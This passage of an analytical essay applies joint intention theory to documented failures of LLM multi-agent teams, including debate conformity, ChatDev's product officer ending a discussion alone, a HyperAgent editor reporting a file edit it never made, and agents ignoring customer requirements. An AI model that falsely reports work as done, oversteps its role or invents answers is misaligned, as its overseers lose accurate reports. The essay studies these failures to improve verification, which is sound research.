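The theory does restrict when the agents may stop. They stay committed until they mutually believe that the goal is achieved or another condition for dropping it is met. While one agent thinks the answer is 14 and the other thinks it is 49, they do not mutually believe that they have given the correct answer, so neither may treat the job as finished. By Theorem 4, an agent convinced of its own answer also has a persistent goal of getting its peer to believe that the pair has the correct answer, so the two would have to keep talking.

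This result depends on how the developer words the goal. If the goal is only that at least one agent states the correct answer, the agents could mutually believe they had achieved it while disagreeing about which of them had done so. The commitment would then end with the choice between 14 and 49 unresolved. A disagreement can block completion only if the goal includes agreeing on a single answer.

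Another exchange might have saved the task. The agent had calculated 49 itself before it saw the peer's solution, and a message pointing out that its answer contradicted its own review could have been enough. But the peer could also have given in and accepted 14. The commitment would then have ended just as properly, because a mutual belief can be false. The theory assumes that agents can always avoid a false mutual belief, but in the painter problem the whole difficulty is reaching the correct one.

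### A duty to heed teammates

Adding a fourth duty, to heed what teammates say, may not resolve the disagreement if heeding means adopting a teammate's answer. The agent would have switched to 49, but the peer, bound by the same duty, would have had to switch to 14. If both revise at the same moment, they swap answers and still disagree.

A softer version would tell agents to treat each other's answers as advice, roughly as multi-agent debate does. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested debate in groups of three agents running on various combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The agents answered alone, then had two rounds to revise their answers using one another's reasoning "as additional advice". A majority vote decided the group's answer. Wynn and colleagues compared the votes before and after discussion on 100 questions from each of three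 test sets, repeating everything with five random seeds.

| Test set | Groups that lost accuracy | Groups that gained | Largest loss (points) | Largest gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 10 | 0 | 8.0 | none |
| MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) | 7 | 3 | 12.0 | 5.6 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 4 | 6 | 6.8 | 4.4 |

The largest loss was on MMLU, where the joint accuracy of one Llama agent and two weaker Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0% after debate. Several of the other changes are within the margin of error. These results show that exchanging answers can make a group less accurate. They aren't a reason to keep agents from discussing the painter problem, which is the kind of question found in GSM8K, where discussion helped more groups than it hurt.

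When agents changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when nobody else in the group shared it. Wynn and colleagues interpret this as social pressure, but the agent may instead have been unsure from the start, because a question that only one agent answers correctly is more likely to be hard. Agents that held on to a correct answer in the first round were also less able to do so in the second, which is a problem for a theory in which the only remedy for disagreement is another exchange.

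Wynn and colleagues rewrote the prompts to tell the agents to maximise a payoff, which was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The agents did not abandon significantly fewer correct answers, and in many cases they abandoned more.

Newer models show signs of the same problem. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes an experiment on 100 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Every set-up used Claude Opus 4.6 with the same tools and differed only in how the agents worked together. One question was whether the price of US crude oil would hit a low of $100 in April, and it did. Three agents forecasting independently gave an average probability of 0.58, a planner with specialists gave 0.55, and agents working in sequence gave 0.85. Three agents that debated for two rounds ended at 0.12, and three that had to keep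 revising until they nearly agreed ended at 0.15.

The paper calls this "minority-view collapse", but the numbers compare separate teams and don't show that any agent in the debate started with a high forecast and gave it up. A second question, on whether the actress Renate Reinsve would receive a Best Actress nomination, comes closer to showing conformity. She was nominated, and four of the set-ups had put the probability between 0.83 and 0.87. The agents that had to reach agreement started with differing forecasts and converged on 0.35. Both questions are among the three on which the set-ups disagreed most, so they are extreme cases. Across all the questions, debate and forced agreement had the worst average scores, but no difference between any two set-ups was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

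### Averaging the expert away

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents should heed only the teammate who knows best, using exercises that psychologists use on human teams. In one, the team has crash-landed on the Moon and must rank 15 items by how useful they are for survival. One agent received the reasoning behind NASA's ranking. Four agents, running on Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini or a mixture, then talked for four rounds and voted. In some runs the prompt also told everyone who the expert was, in wording the researchers had optimised to make the others defer.

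The team's ranking error was 78.7% higher than the expert's when the team wasn't told who the expert was, and 81.8% higher when it was. In a similar exercise about a shipwreck, the figures were 55.6% and 58.6%. Naming the expert seemed to help only in the third exercise, choosing a student president, where the gap fell from 98.7% to 73.5%, but that difference is within measurement uncertainty. So an instruction to defer made little difference, even though it states the duty to heed the expert about as directly as a developer could.

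One of the Moon conversations closely resembles the painter trace. An agent wants to move a portable heating unit up the list. The expert refuses, explaining that the team will be on the sunlit side of the Moon and that the spacesuits control their own temperature. A third agent replies that the expert "raises valid points", and proposes eighth place as a compromise. Like the painter agent, it acknowledges the correct view and doesn't act on it. Unlike the painter agent, it at least changes its position to be closer to its teammates'.

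Pappu and colleagues had a language model classify such moves in 30 conversations per exercise. In two of the three exercises, teams did worse the more their non-experts proposed compromises (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69 with the gap between team and expert) and better the more the non-experts deferred. Teams also did worse when the expert was accommodating. The third exercise, about a shipwreck, showed the same tendencies, but they were not statistically significant. These correlations don't show that compromising caused the errors.

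The paper reports a loss of up to 41.1% on standard benchmarks for language models, measured against an imaginary team that gets a question right whenever any member does. On the hardest benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, the imaginary team scored 47.5% and the real team scored 28%. According to the abstract, the loss persists even when the team knows who the expert is, but the 28% comes from teams without that information. Teams that had it scored 36%, a loss of 24%, and beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. However, the researchers gave these teams unusual help by choosing the expert for each question based on which model had answered correctly.

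Compromise may also protect a team from sabotage. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the results hardly suffered. They suspect that the averaging that dilutes an expert's influence also dilutes a saboteur's. A team whose members had to defer to whoever sounded most knowledgeable would lose that protection.

### A duty to answer disagreement

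The painter agent gave its peer's answer too little weight, and the agents in the debates often gave wrong answers too much weight. No fixed instruction about how far to trust teammates would correct both errors. A defensible duty would therefore cover how an agent handles a conflict without specifying who should win. If a teammate's claim about the joint goal contradicts an agent's own, the agent might be required to find the step where their reasoning diverges, check it, and tell the teammate what it now believes and why before submitting its answer as the team's. If it can't resolve the conflict, it would have to report the answer as disputed.

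In the painter problem, both lines of reasoning reach 49, but the agent's goes on to subtract 35. The agent could have caught the error by checking what the 49 hours stood for. They were the time needed for the seven unpainted rooms, so there was nothing left to subtract. In the Moon exercise, the agent that proposed eighth place would have had to say what was wrong with the expert's point about spacesuits. It could also have deferred because the expert had information it lacked, which is a good reason. In a debate, an agent that was the only one with a correct answer could keep it until someone found a mistake in it.

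The weakness of this duty is that language models can produce reasons for almost anything. The painter agent was completely confident that it had found an error that didn't exist. An outside check helps with only some mistakes. A calculator would have shown that the peer hadn't made the alleged error, but it wouldn't have caught the agent's own mistake, because the subtraction 49 − 35 = 14 is correct. The failure of the payoff prompt also suggests that writing the duty into a prompt may not be enough to make agents follow it.

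A duty to answer disagreement would have to be added to joint intention theory. The duty to persist might give an agent reason to look at evidence that its answer is wrong, but that duty ends once the agent believes it has achieved the goal, and an agent that is sure of its answer already believes that. The theory also assumes that an agent's beliefs are consistent, so it doesn't describe an agent that endorses 49 and submits 14.

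## Ending too early: a discussion closed without agreement and an edit never made

Under joint intention theory, a joint goal ends only when the teammates mutually believe that it is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, so one agent's opinion that the work is finished isn't enough. Cemri and colleagues describe two failures that bear on this rule. In ChatDev, the simulated software company, an agent closed a discussion before its partner had agreed. In HyperAgent, the bug-fixing system, an agent reported an edit it had never made.

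### The product officer closes the discussion

Work in ChatDev starts with a conversation between the chief executive (CEO) and the chief product officer (CPO) about what to build. In some runs the CPO ended this conversation before the CEO had agreed and before they had dealt with all the constraints in the task. Cemri and colleagues labelled this FM-1.2 (disobeying the role specification), because the CPO was making a decision that belonged to the CEO. FM-1.2 makes up 1.50% of the failures they recorded. The behaviour would also fit premature termination (FM-3.1), which makes up 6.20%.

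Under joint intention theory, the CPO's fault was ending a joint goal alone, regardless of its rank. The CEO would have committed the same fault by closing the discussion before the CPO agreed.

The evidence of a joint goal is better here than in the painter problem. ChatDev's original role prompts told the agents that they shared a common interest in completing the customer's task, and the default instructions for the opening discussion told them to close it once everyone had given an opinion and all of them agreed. The goal was therefore to decide together, which the CPO couldn't achieve by deciding alone.

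If the CPO thought the matter was still open when it closed the discussion, it broke the duty to persist, which required it to keep talking. If it thought the two had settled the matter, it broke the duty to make that mutually believed, because the conversation ended with its own message and the CEO had no chance to confirm or object.

However, the CPO may have mistaken something the CEO wrote for agreement. An agent that thinks its partner already shares its belief has nothing left to report, so the CPO would have misjudged the CEO but not broken the rule. An annotator could often use the CEO's last message to distinguish this mistake from a violation. If the CEO had just asked for a change and the CPO's reply discussed it, the CPO could hardly have thought they agreed.

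In every case, the agents stopped without one proposing to close and the other answering. Tambe's agents form a joint commitment through a request and a confirmation, and they could end one the same way. In ChatDev, either agent can end a conversation alone by writing the fixed marker. A developer could change this with a few lines of code that keep the conversation open until both agents have written the marker followed by the same decision. Some pairs would never agree, so the developer would also need another way to end the conversation, such as a message limit that both agents know about.

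The CPO's conduct is also evidence about how well prompts control agents' behaviour. Both agents were told that they shared a goal and when to stop, but some agents still stopped too early. Prompts that told agents to maximise a payoff or named the expert on the team had similarly disappointing results. However, annotators marked only failures, so they recorded nothing when the CPO waited for the CEO's agreement, and these traces don't show how often the instructions worked.

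### Giving one agent the last word

Cemri and colleagues tried two ways of repairing ChatDev. In the first, they rewrote the role prompts to remove the sentence about a common interest and to give the higher-ranking agent in each conversation the authority to end it. In the second, they changed ChatDev's usual single pass through its phases so that the work went back for more review until the chief technology officer (CTO) confirmed that the program satisfied all the reviews or the system reached a maximum number of rounds.

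They tested both versions on 32 tasks that require a complete program and on HumanEval, a set of 164 problems that each require one short Python function.

They also tested two changes to AG2's pair of math-solving agents, using 200 word problems with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. One was a clearer prompt with a section on checking the answer. The other replaced the pair with three agents. A Problem Solver reasoned through the problem, a Coder wrote and ran a program to solve it, and a Verifier, the only agent that could end the conversation, reviewed their discussion.

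| Version | ChatDev, 32 programs | ChatDev, HumanEval | AG2 with GPT-4 | AG2 with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 89.6% | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| New prompts | 34.4% | 90.3% | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| New structure | 40.6% | 91.5% | 85.50% | 88.83% |

The ChatDev results on complete programs look impressive, but they rest on very few tasks. Since every version attempted the same tasks, a fair comparison counts the tasks whose result changed. The best case for the CTO's loop is that it kept all eight of the original successes and added five. If the loop actually made no difference, each changed result would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, and the probability that all five would go the same way is

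2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

This is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and losing any of the original successes with the loop would weaken the evidence. For the new role prompts, which added three successes, the same calculation gives 0.25. On HumanEval, the loop's gain of 1.9 points is about three more functions out of 164. A single short function gives a CEO and a CPO little to discuss, so HumanEval may also be a poor test of the benefits of better discussions.

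In AG2, giving the Verifier the last word raised GPT-4's accuracy by 0.75 points, or one or two problems out of 200. A difference of this size would often arise by chance (p = 0.4). With GPT-4o the gain was 4.58 points, or about nine problems (p = 0.03). Cemri and colleagues ran each version six times, so the GPT-4o gain is probably not due to chance variation between runs. But every run used the same problems, so the results don't show whether the gain would carry over to different ones.

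The new prompt in AG2 kept the original two agents and told them to check their work. With GPT-4, they did better than the team that added a Verifier, a third agent with the sole right to stop. With GPT-4o, the two approaches did about equally well.

### Sign-off and mutual belief

Even with more tasks, these experiments would be weak tests of the duty to stop only by mutual belief, because each changed several things at once. The new ChatDev prompts changed both the role descriptions and the authority to end discussions. The loop gave the programmer more chances to fix the code, which could raise the success rate even if the CTO judged poorly when to stop. AG2's new structure introduced three specialised roles and also gave the Verifier the exclusive right to end the conversation.

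Cemri and colleagues also give two descriptions of the change that brought the 15.6-point gain. The main text credits an added step that checks the program against the task's high-level objectives. The appendix describes the loop that runs until the CTO confirms the reviews. Both could be true of the same change if the CTO checked the objectives before confirming. But the first suggests that a better check produced the gain, while the second suggests that a stricter rule for ending did, and only a gain from the stricter rule would support joint intention theory.

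A more basic difficulty is that one agent's sign-off doesn't establish a mutual belief. Under the new role prompts, the CEO can close the discussion while the CPO still sees an unmet constraint, which is the original failure with the roles reversed. The Verifier in AG2 can likewise end a conversation while the Problem Solver and the Coder disagree.

Authority can be compatible with the theory if the agents accept it from the start. Suppose the CEO and the CPO both understand their goal as a design that the CEO has approved. Once the CEO announces its approval, the goal is achieved, and anyone who reads the announcement knows it. Many human companies work this way, and an employee who disagrees with a decision can still recognise that the discussion is over. This goal is less demanding, since the CPO no longer has to be convinced. If the CPO knows about a constraint that the CEO has missed,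 the duty to persist gives it reason to speak up, but the CEO may decide before it does.

A direct test of the duty would keep the model, the prompts and the number of review rounds fixed, and change only the rule for closing a discussion. One version would let either agent close it, another would let only a named agent do so, and a third would require both to confirm the same decision. Researchers could also count how often the second agent refused to confirm. If it almost never refused, the confirmation step would add little beyond an extra message.

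Language-model agents often agree too readily. In most of the failed debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, the agents reached agreement, which the CPO failed to do, but they were still wrong. A second confirmation helps only if the agent giving it has checked the matter independently.

A later redesign produced a larger improvement, which has the same limits as evidence. Cemri, Pan and colleagues used MAST's labels to diagnose a team of agents built with LangChain, a toolkit for language-model software. They replaced a redundant agent with one the team lacked, and let the agents keep information from earlier steps. Task performance rose by 53% with the same underlying model. They made both changes together, and neither concerns who may declare the work finished.

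### The Flask edit

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) designed HyperAgent to imitate how human developers work, from the first plan to a final verification. Cemri and colleagues describe a run in which its task was to improve Flask, a Python toolkit for building websites.

Flask's `from_file` function loads an application's settings. At the time, it always opened the settings file in text mode. Python's standard reader for TOML, a common settings format, needs the file opened in binary mode, so using the two together caused an error. The user who reported the problem suggested adding a parameter to let the caller choose the mode.

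The Editor reported that it had made this change, with a parameter called `mode`, but a test the Executor later ran showed that the edit had never reached the file.

The joint goal is easy to find in this case. The Planner gives instructions and the Editor accepts them, so the two share the goal of changing `from_file` as a step towards the team's goal of fixing the bug.

The Editor's report is also good evidence of what it believed. An error message from the editing tool wouldn't be enough to show that the Editor knew the edit had failed, because it may not have taken the message into account. If the Editor had written in its reasoning that the edit had failed and then told the Planner that it had worked, it would have known that its goal was unmet. Stopping would then have broken the duty to persist.

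If the Editor did believe its own report, it kept the duty to report status. Let p be the statement that `from_file` has the new parameter. The Editor believes p, so Theorem 4 requires it to make p mutually believed, and the way to do this is to tell the Planner. Once the Planner accepts the report, the two mutually believe p. Their commitment to the edit then ends, exactly as the definition allows:

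BEL(Editor, p) → report → MB(Editor, Planner, p) → the joint goal to make the edit ends

The definitions never require p to be true, and they set no standard for how carefully the Editor must check. Here the duty even did some harm, because in fulfilling it the Editor passed its mistake on to the Planner. If the Editor had said nothing, the Planner might have looked at the file.

The CPO broke the rule about stopping but may still have chosen a suitable product, while the Editor followed the rule yet left the function unchanged.

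Levesque and colleagues assume that agents can always reach the correct mutual belief. That is reasonable for a driver who recognises his own street, but much less so for an agent that learns about a file only through the output of its tools and can write a fluent account of an edit whether or not the edit succeeded.

### Withdrawing a false report

The Executor's test showed that an edit the team had counted as finished was not. Joint intention theory doesn't directly cover this case, because its duty to report status applies only to goals that are achieved or impossible. If the Planner had accepted the Editor's report, the commitment to make the edit had also already ended, and the theory has no rule that revives it.

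The team's larger goal still applied, so all the agents had to keep working on the bug until they mutually believed that they had fixed it. The Executor would have had to tell the Planner what the test had shown, and the Planner would have had to send the Editor back to the file. If the Planner had read the test result and declared the task complete, it would have broken the duty to persist. The theory therefore requires the right conduct here, but only because the edit was part of a larger goal. Two agents whose whole task was to make one edit would have no such goal.

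Developers could close this gap by explicitly requiring an agent that learns an earlier report was false to withdraw it by telling every agent that received it. People routinely do this, for instance when someone tells the whole team that yesterday's fix didn't work. Language-model agents probably need the rule more, because a false report stays in each recipient's message history and can keep influencing what that agent writes.

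A correct report probably would not have saved the task, however. Flask's developers eventually solved the problem slightly differently, by giving `from_file` a parameter called `text`, which a caller sets to false for binary mode. The project's test for loading TOML files, a copy of which is in Debian's *test_config.py*, calls the function with `text=False`. Python raises an error when a caller uses a parameter name that a function doesn't have, so a version with `mode` alone would fail this test. If success depended on passing this test, the Editor's change would have failed even if it had reached the file.

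The Editor could hardly have guessed the name that Flask's developers would choose. So although communication did break down in the Flask run, that may not have caused the failure. An annotator asked to find the step whose correction would have turned failure into success might have to pass over the false report and select the choice of name, which no duty to a teammate covers.

### Evidence for a report

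The contractor in Levesque and colleagues' comparison has to show the client that the work is complete. Their formal definition requires less, because an agent has done its duty once it is believed, even without proof. A developer could follow the comparison instead and require evidence with each report. The Editor would have to reread the file after editing it and send the Planner the changed lines. A language model can invent those lines too, so it would be safer to have an ordinary program compare the file before and after the edit and attach the difference to the report.

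In a December 2025 post written with researchers at IBM, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) give similar advice based on other failures. They applied MAST to runs on ITBench, a set of tasks in which agents do the work of a company's technical staff, such as finding out why a service has gone down. The best-known measure of performance on such tests is the share of tasks solved. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) point out in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* that this measure doesn't show why agents failed the other tasks.

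Incorrect verification appeared in nearly all the failures. The agents also often lost track of whether they were finished, so some stopped too early and others didn't recognise that they should stop. Cemri and colleagues count this confusion as a fatal failure rather than messy behaviour that a run can survive. Stronger models had fewer faults per run but hadn't eliminated them. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 2.6 failure modes per run, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B averaged 5.3.

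The post advises against letting a language model declare its own success. A task should count as finished only when an outside tool confirms it, for example by showing that an alert has cleared, and ordinary code should decide when the run ends. The post bases these recommendations on the failures and offers no controlled comparison with teams that followed them. Such a check would still have caught the missing Flask edit at once, since a program can easily tell whether a file has changed.

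An outside check can catch only the problems it tests for. Comparing two versions of a file would show that the Editor had added `mode`, but not that the change would fail Flask's own test. ChatDev's reviewers were similarly limited, often checking little more than whether a program ran.

With this approach, the software around the agents determines when they stop, rather than the agents' own beliefs. It can still produce a mutual belief if the program announces the result to every agent, and that belief is more likely to be true than one based only on the Editor's claim. But the approach works only when there is something to measure, and no signal like a cleared alert shows that a CEO and a CPO have chosen the right product for a customer. For a decision like that, the most that code can check is whether both agents have confirmed the same choice, and ChatDev's code ended the conversation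 after only one of them had confirmed.

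## Failing to end: an unsolvable problem and a partner that says "Continue"

ChatDev's product officer closed a discussion too early, whereas an agent in a MathChat run on AG2 had good reason to stop but no way to do so. Cemri and colleagues labelled the MathChat run FM-1.5 (unaware of termination conditions), the third most common failure mode in their data, at 12.4% of failures.

### The ribbon problem

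The math problem was about Monica, her ribbon and some gift bows, but it left out how much ribbon she had and how much each bow used. The Assistant wrote that the problem had no solution without this information and gave an example of what it needed, a total of 120 inches. Its partner, a proxy for the user, replied, "Continue. Please keep solving the problem until you need to query." It added that any answer should go in a box, a formatting command placed around the final answer. The Assistant explained again that it lacked information and got the same reply. It apologised, wrote that it "really" needed more information, and got the same reply a third time.

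The proxy is an ordinary program. *MathChat* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes how it searches each message from the language model for Python code, runs any code it finds and sends back the result. If it finds none, it sends the "Continue" message. The conversation ends only when the proxy detects a boxed answer or reaches a message limit, which Wu and colleagues set at 15 in their tests. The proxy can tell the model to try a new approach if the model submits the same code twice, but has no such response to repeated prose.

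The "Continue" message is useful because models sometimes stop halfway. In another run, the Assistant wrote down a formula for a forgotten quiz score without working it out, and the message got it to finish, although its answer was wrong. In the ribbon run, the Assistant had nothing to finish. The prompt told it to box its answer, but not that the box would end the conversation or what to do if there was no answer. So the Assistant was unaware of the termination conditions mainly because nobody had told it about them. A less honest Assistant could have ended the run at once by assuming 120 inches and boxing a made-up number.

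Other data suggest that FM-1.5 depends heavily on how a system ends its conversations. When Cemri and colleagues ran the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, in two simulated software companies, their automated annotator found this failure mode in 94 of 100 ChatDev runs and 3 of 100 MetaGPT runs. ChatDev relies on its agents to decide when each conversation is over, while MetaGPT passes work along an assembly line.

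The evidence that FM-1.5 causes failure is weaker. It appeared only in failed runs when the annotator didn't know the outcomes, but the published percentages seem to correspond to just two of ChatDev's 20 failures and two of MetaGPT's 18. If four such runs had fallen at random among all 60, the chance of all four being failures would have been

(38/60) × (37/59) × (36/58) × (35/57) ≈ 0.15

### A report that never gets through

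In its first message, the proxy invites the Assistant to solve the problem with it and tells it to "wait for me to give the results". The Assistant starts work, so the two appear to have a joint goal. But the proxy would have replied "Continue" even to a message unrelated to the problem, so the reply is no evidence that it believes or wants anything. Strictly, the Assistant has no teammate and no obligations to the proxy. But the Assistant can't easily detect this, and if it were built to follow joint intention theory, it would probably treat the proxy as a teammate.

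Let p be the statement that the pair has found the number the problem asks for. After reading the problem, the Assistant believes that p will never be true. The duty to report status requires it to make this mutually believed, and it immediately tells the proxy. The proxy forms no belief, so no mutual belief arises. Theorem 3 then applies to the Assistant after every reply:

BEL(Assistant, □¬p) ∧ ¬MB(Assistant, Proxy, □¬p) → PGOAL(Assistant, MB(Assistant, Proxy, □¬p))

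The left side stays true, so the Assistant has to keep trying to inform its partner. Complying fully with the theory therefore produces a loop.

One could object that the Assistant thought the goal was still possible and only needed a measurement that the user might supply. In that case its messages were requests for clarification, and the duty to persist required it to keep asking. The proxy can't supply the measurement or pass the request to a person, so the same loop would occur.

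Theorem 3 relies on an assumption that Levesque and colleagues make for simplicity, that agents can always reach the correct mutual belief. Suppose the Assistant realises that its partner is a program that will never believe anything. In the theory, an agent's goals must be consistent with its beliefs, so the Assistant can no longer have the goal of informing its partner:

BEL(Assistant, □¬MB(Assistant, Proxy, □¬p)) → ¬GOAL(Assistant, ◇MB(Assistant, Proxy, □¬p))

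It also cannot go back to wanting p, which it believes is impossible. It therefore has no weak goal of any kind, but the UNTIL clause still requires one. This is Kautz's problem again, one level up. When an agent privately gives up on p, the joint commitment ends, but the agent still has the weak goal of telling its partner, which keeps the team coordinated. An agent that also gives up on telling its partner no longer has that goal.

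### Writing an escape clause

Levesque and colleagues suggest in a footnote that agents can get around this difficulty with the escape clause q. The commitment ends once the agents mutually believe that q is false, for example because an expiry date has passed.

A clause for the ribbon problem should refer to events that both agents can detect. "The problem has no solution" would be useless, because the proxy can't judge that. The Assistant could instead report missing data with a fixed phrase, which the proxy would look for just as it looks for a box. Let r be the number of such reports since the proxy last supplied new information, t the current time and T a deadline:

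q = (r < 2) ∧ (t < T)

¬q = (r ≥ 2) ∨ (t ≥ T)

The agents' commitment is then JPG(Assistant, Proxy, p, q). With a ten-minute deadline, it can be written as a stopping rule: *Stop after two reports of missing data with no new information in between, or after ten minutes, whichever comes first. Record the problem as unanswered, and include any report of missing data.* Requiring a second report gives the partner one chance to supply the data or dispute the first report. Both agents need this rule from the start, the Assistant in its prompt and the proxy in its code.

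With this rule, the ribbon conversation would have ended after the Assistant's second message. But an Assistant could also use the rule to avoid problems that are hard but solvable, so someone would have to check a sample of its reports.

Cemri and colleagues used a simpler remedy in their revised versions of MathChat, telling the agents to put "None" in the box if a problem lacked necessary data. The original proxy could act on this without new code, since it stops at any boxed answer. Both the clearer prompt and the three-agent team included the instruction, so some of their accuracy gains may have come from it rather than from better checking or giving the Verifier the last word.

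### What a unilateral time-out gives up

MathChat's message limit would also have ended the loop eventually. But the limit is in the proxy's code and the Assistant's prompt doesn't mention it, so the proxy stops when it reaches the limit, without the agents mutually believing ¬q, and their commitment remains in place.

This does little harm in a two-agent math conversation, because the Assistant does nothing more until someone sends it another message. The main harm is that when a run stops at the limit, people can't tell without reading the log whether the problem was unsolvable or the Assistant was one step from the answer.

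An unannounced time-out can waste more work in a larger team. If HyperAgent's Planner timed out without telling its subordinates, they could keep working on a bug fix that nobody was waiting for. Unannounced time-outs also undermine the reason for persisting, which is that a partner will say if the goal becomes hopeless. If either partner may quit silently, every long silence raises the doubts that broke up the original convoy. A time limit that both know about avoids this, because each knows when the other will stop.

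### Two generals and a messenger

If messages can get lost, it may be impossible to fully inform even a partner capable of belief. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) explains this with the coordinated attack problem. Two generals are camped on opposite hills above an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture, and neither will attack unless sure that the other will too.

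General A sends General B a proposal to attack at dawn. A can't rely on B until he knows the proposal arrived, so B sends back an acknowledgement. But B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and A won't attack without it. A therefore has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on.

No number of messages is enough for the generals to coordinate an attack. Suppose that some plan works and that n is the smallest number of delivered messages after which the generals attack. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan never lets one general attack alone, the other must attack even if the message didn't arrive. So n − 1 messages would have been enough, which contradicts the choice of n. That leaves n = 0, but without any messages the generals have no plan to attack.

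What the generals lack is common knowledge. If Eφ means that everyone in a group knows φ, and E²φ that everyone knows that everyone knows it, then

Cφ = Eφ ∧ E²φ ∧ E³φ ∧ …

Each delivered message adds at most one level of mutual knowledge. Halpern and Moses prove that when communication isn't guaranteed, a group can have common knowledge only of things that would have been common knowledge even if no message had arrived. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* points out that the delivery of a message can therefore never be common knowledge, which is the consequence that matters most for reports.

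Joint intention theory requires mutual belief, which is easier to reach than common knowledge because it can be false. An agent could assume that every message it sends arrives, but if one is lost, the agent will think the matter is closed while its partner keeps working. Levesque and colleagues assume a guarantee of correct mutual belief, which an unreliable channel rules out.

Agents that only need to stop working on an unsolvable problem face much less danger than the generals. They don't have to stop at the same moment, and if the last acknowledgement gets lost, one of them may waste a little time. Resending a report until the partner answers is usually enough. Most language-model teams probably run inside one program that rarely loses messages, so the problem mainly concerns agents on separate computers.

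The result does affect which escape clause to choose. If the agents share a clock, then at five o'clock the time is common knowledge, even if every message has been lost. A deadline that both agents had from the start therefore works over any channel. A limit on the number of messages or reports is less reliable, because the agents' counts may differ if some are lost.

### When a shared transcript is enough

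Common knowledge is much easier to reach when agents don't depend on separate messages. Halpern and Moses consider processors that share one memory and base all their knowledge on its contents. Anything one processor knows is then common knowledge among all of them. A transcript that every agent reads in full before it acts comes close to such a shared memory. If the agents also know that they all read it, one report in the transcript can replace endless acknowledgements.

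However, the agents still have to understand what they read. A shared transcript would not have helped in the ribbon conversation, because the proxy already received every word.

Sending each agent its own copy of a report isn't equivalent either. Halpern and Moses show why with a puzzle about children who may have mud on their foreheads and can see every forehead but their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone can prove that they are. If two are muddy, both say no at first, because each sees mud on the other. Each then reasons that if their own forehead were clean, the other would have seen no mud and said yes. So when he asks again, both say yes. Telling each child privately wouldn't have helped, because both muddy children could already see some mud, and neither would have known that he had told the other.

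A program that copies a report into each agent's private history is like the father taking each child aside. In AppWorld, the Supervisor talks with each app agent separately. If it told both the phone agent and the music agent that the task was impossible, each would believe this without knowing whether the other did. Listing the recipients in the message, as e-mail does, would largely solve this if messages arrive reliably.

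Truncated histories are harder to deal with. Language models can read only a limited amount of text at once, so systems often cut or summarise the older part of a long conversation. Halpern and Moses note that a processor whose knowledge depends only on its current state can forget things, because different pasts may lead to the same state. Similarly, if the system has cut a report that the goal is impossible, the agent may be left as if it had never received the report, and may start work on the goal again. Its partner may still have the report but can't tell what the agent has lost.

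Joint intention theory doesn't require the partner to send a reminder, because the commitment and the duty to report both ended when both agents believed that the goal was impossible. A developer would have to build the reminder into the software, for example by keeping a permanent list of finished and abandoned goals in every agent's prompt.

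## Lost task specifications: a word game, a chess program and a forgotten library

A team of agents can keep every commitment its members made to one another and still deliver something the customer didn't ask for. MAST has several labels for this outcome. Disobeying the task specification (FM-1.1) makes up 11.8% of the failures that Cemri and colleagues recorded, incorrect verification (FM-3.3) 9.1%, missing or incomplete verification (FM-3.2) 8.2%, task derailment (FM-2.3) 7.4% and loss of conversation history (FM-1.4) 2.8%. The duties in joint intention theory depend on what an agent believes, so they apply differently to each of these failures. An agent that wrongly thinks it has met a requirement, for example, has different duties from one that has forgotten the requirement.

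### A word list the customer had ruled out

In Wordle, the player has six tries to guess a five-letter word that changes every day. Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev for a standard version, and the resulting program took its words from a small fixed list. It's hard to call this disobedience, since the original Wordle also used a list fixed in advance. The researchers then explicitly ruled out a fixed word bank and asked for a random new word each day. ChatDev used a fixed list again, and the new program also accepted invalid input.

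Another request was for a chess game in which players type their moves in standard notation. ChatDev's program instead asked for the coordinates of a piece's starting and destination squares, which is easier to program. In standard notation, Nf3 means that a knight moves to f3. Each player starts with two knights, so the program has to use the rules of movement to work out which one can get there. Given two sets of coordinates, it can simply move whatever piece is on the first square.

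The agents could still see both requests, because each of ChatDev's role prompts repeats the customer's task. They also received other agents' decisions, but not the discussions behind them, because the system passes only the solutions from earlier phases to later ones (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *ChatDev*). A programmer agent might therefore receive a request that forbids a word list along with a design that includes one, and treat the design as the team's settled answer.

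The four-question test stops early in both runs. The agents shared the goal of completing the customer's task, since their prompts gave them that goal and they started work on it. But an agent doesn't necessarily adopt every requirement in its prompt. Judging by what they built, the agents were jointly committed to building a Wordle game with a word list and a chess game with coordinates, and they succeeded at both.

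One could instead describe the agents' shared goal as doing whatever the customer had asked. The second question is then whether any agent realised that the program didn't do this. An agent that noticed the forbidden list and did nothing about it would have broken the duty to persist, but the finished program isn't evidence that any agent noticed.

Cemri and colleagues blame the way ChatDev is designed to interpret requirements, noting that clearer role prompts improved its results with the same model and the same requests. The second Wordle run shows that vague wording wasn't the whole problem, but it doesn't separate the effect of the design from that of the model. A fairer test would give the explicit request to the same model working alone. Many of the Wordle programs in the model's training data probably contain a word list, so it might use one even without a team.

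### Counting the user as a teammate

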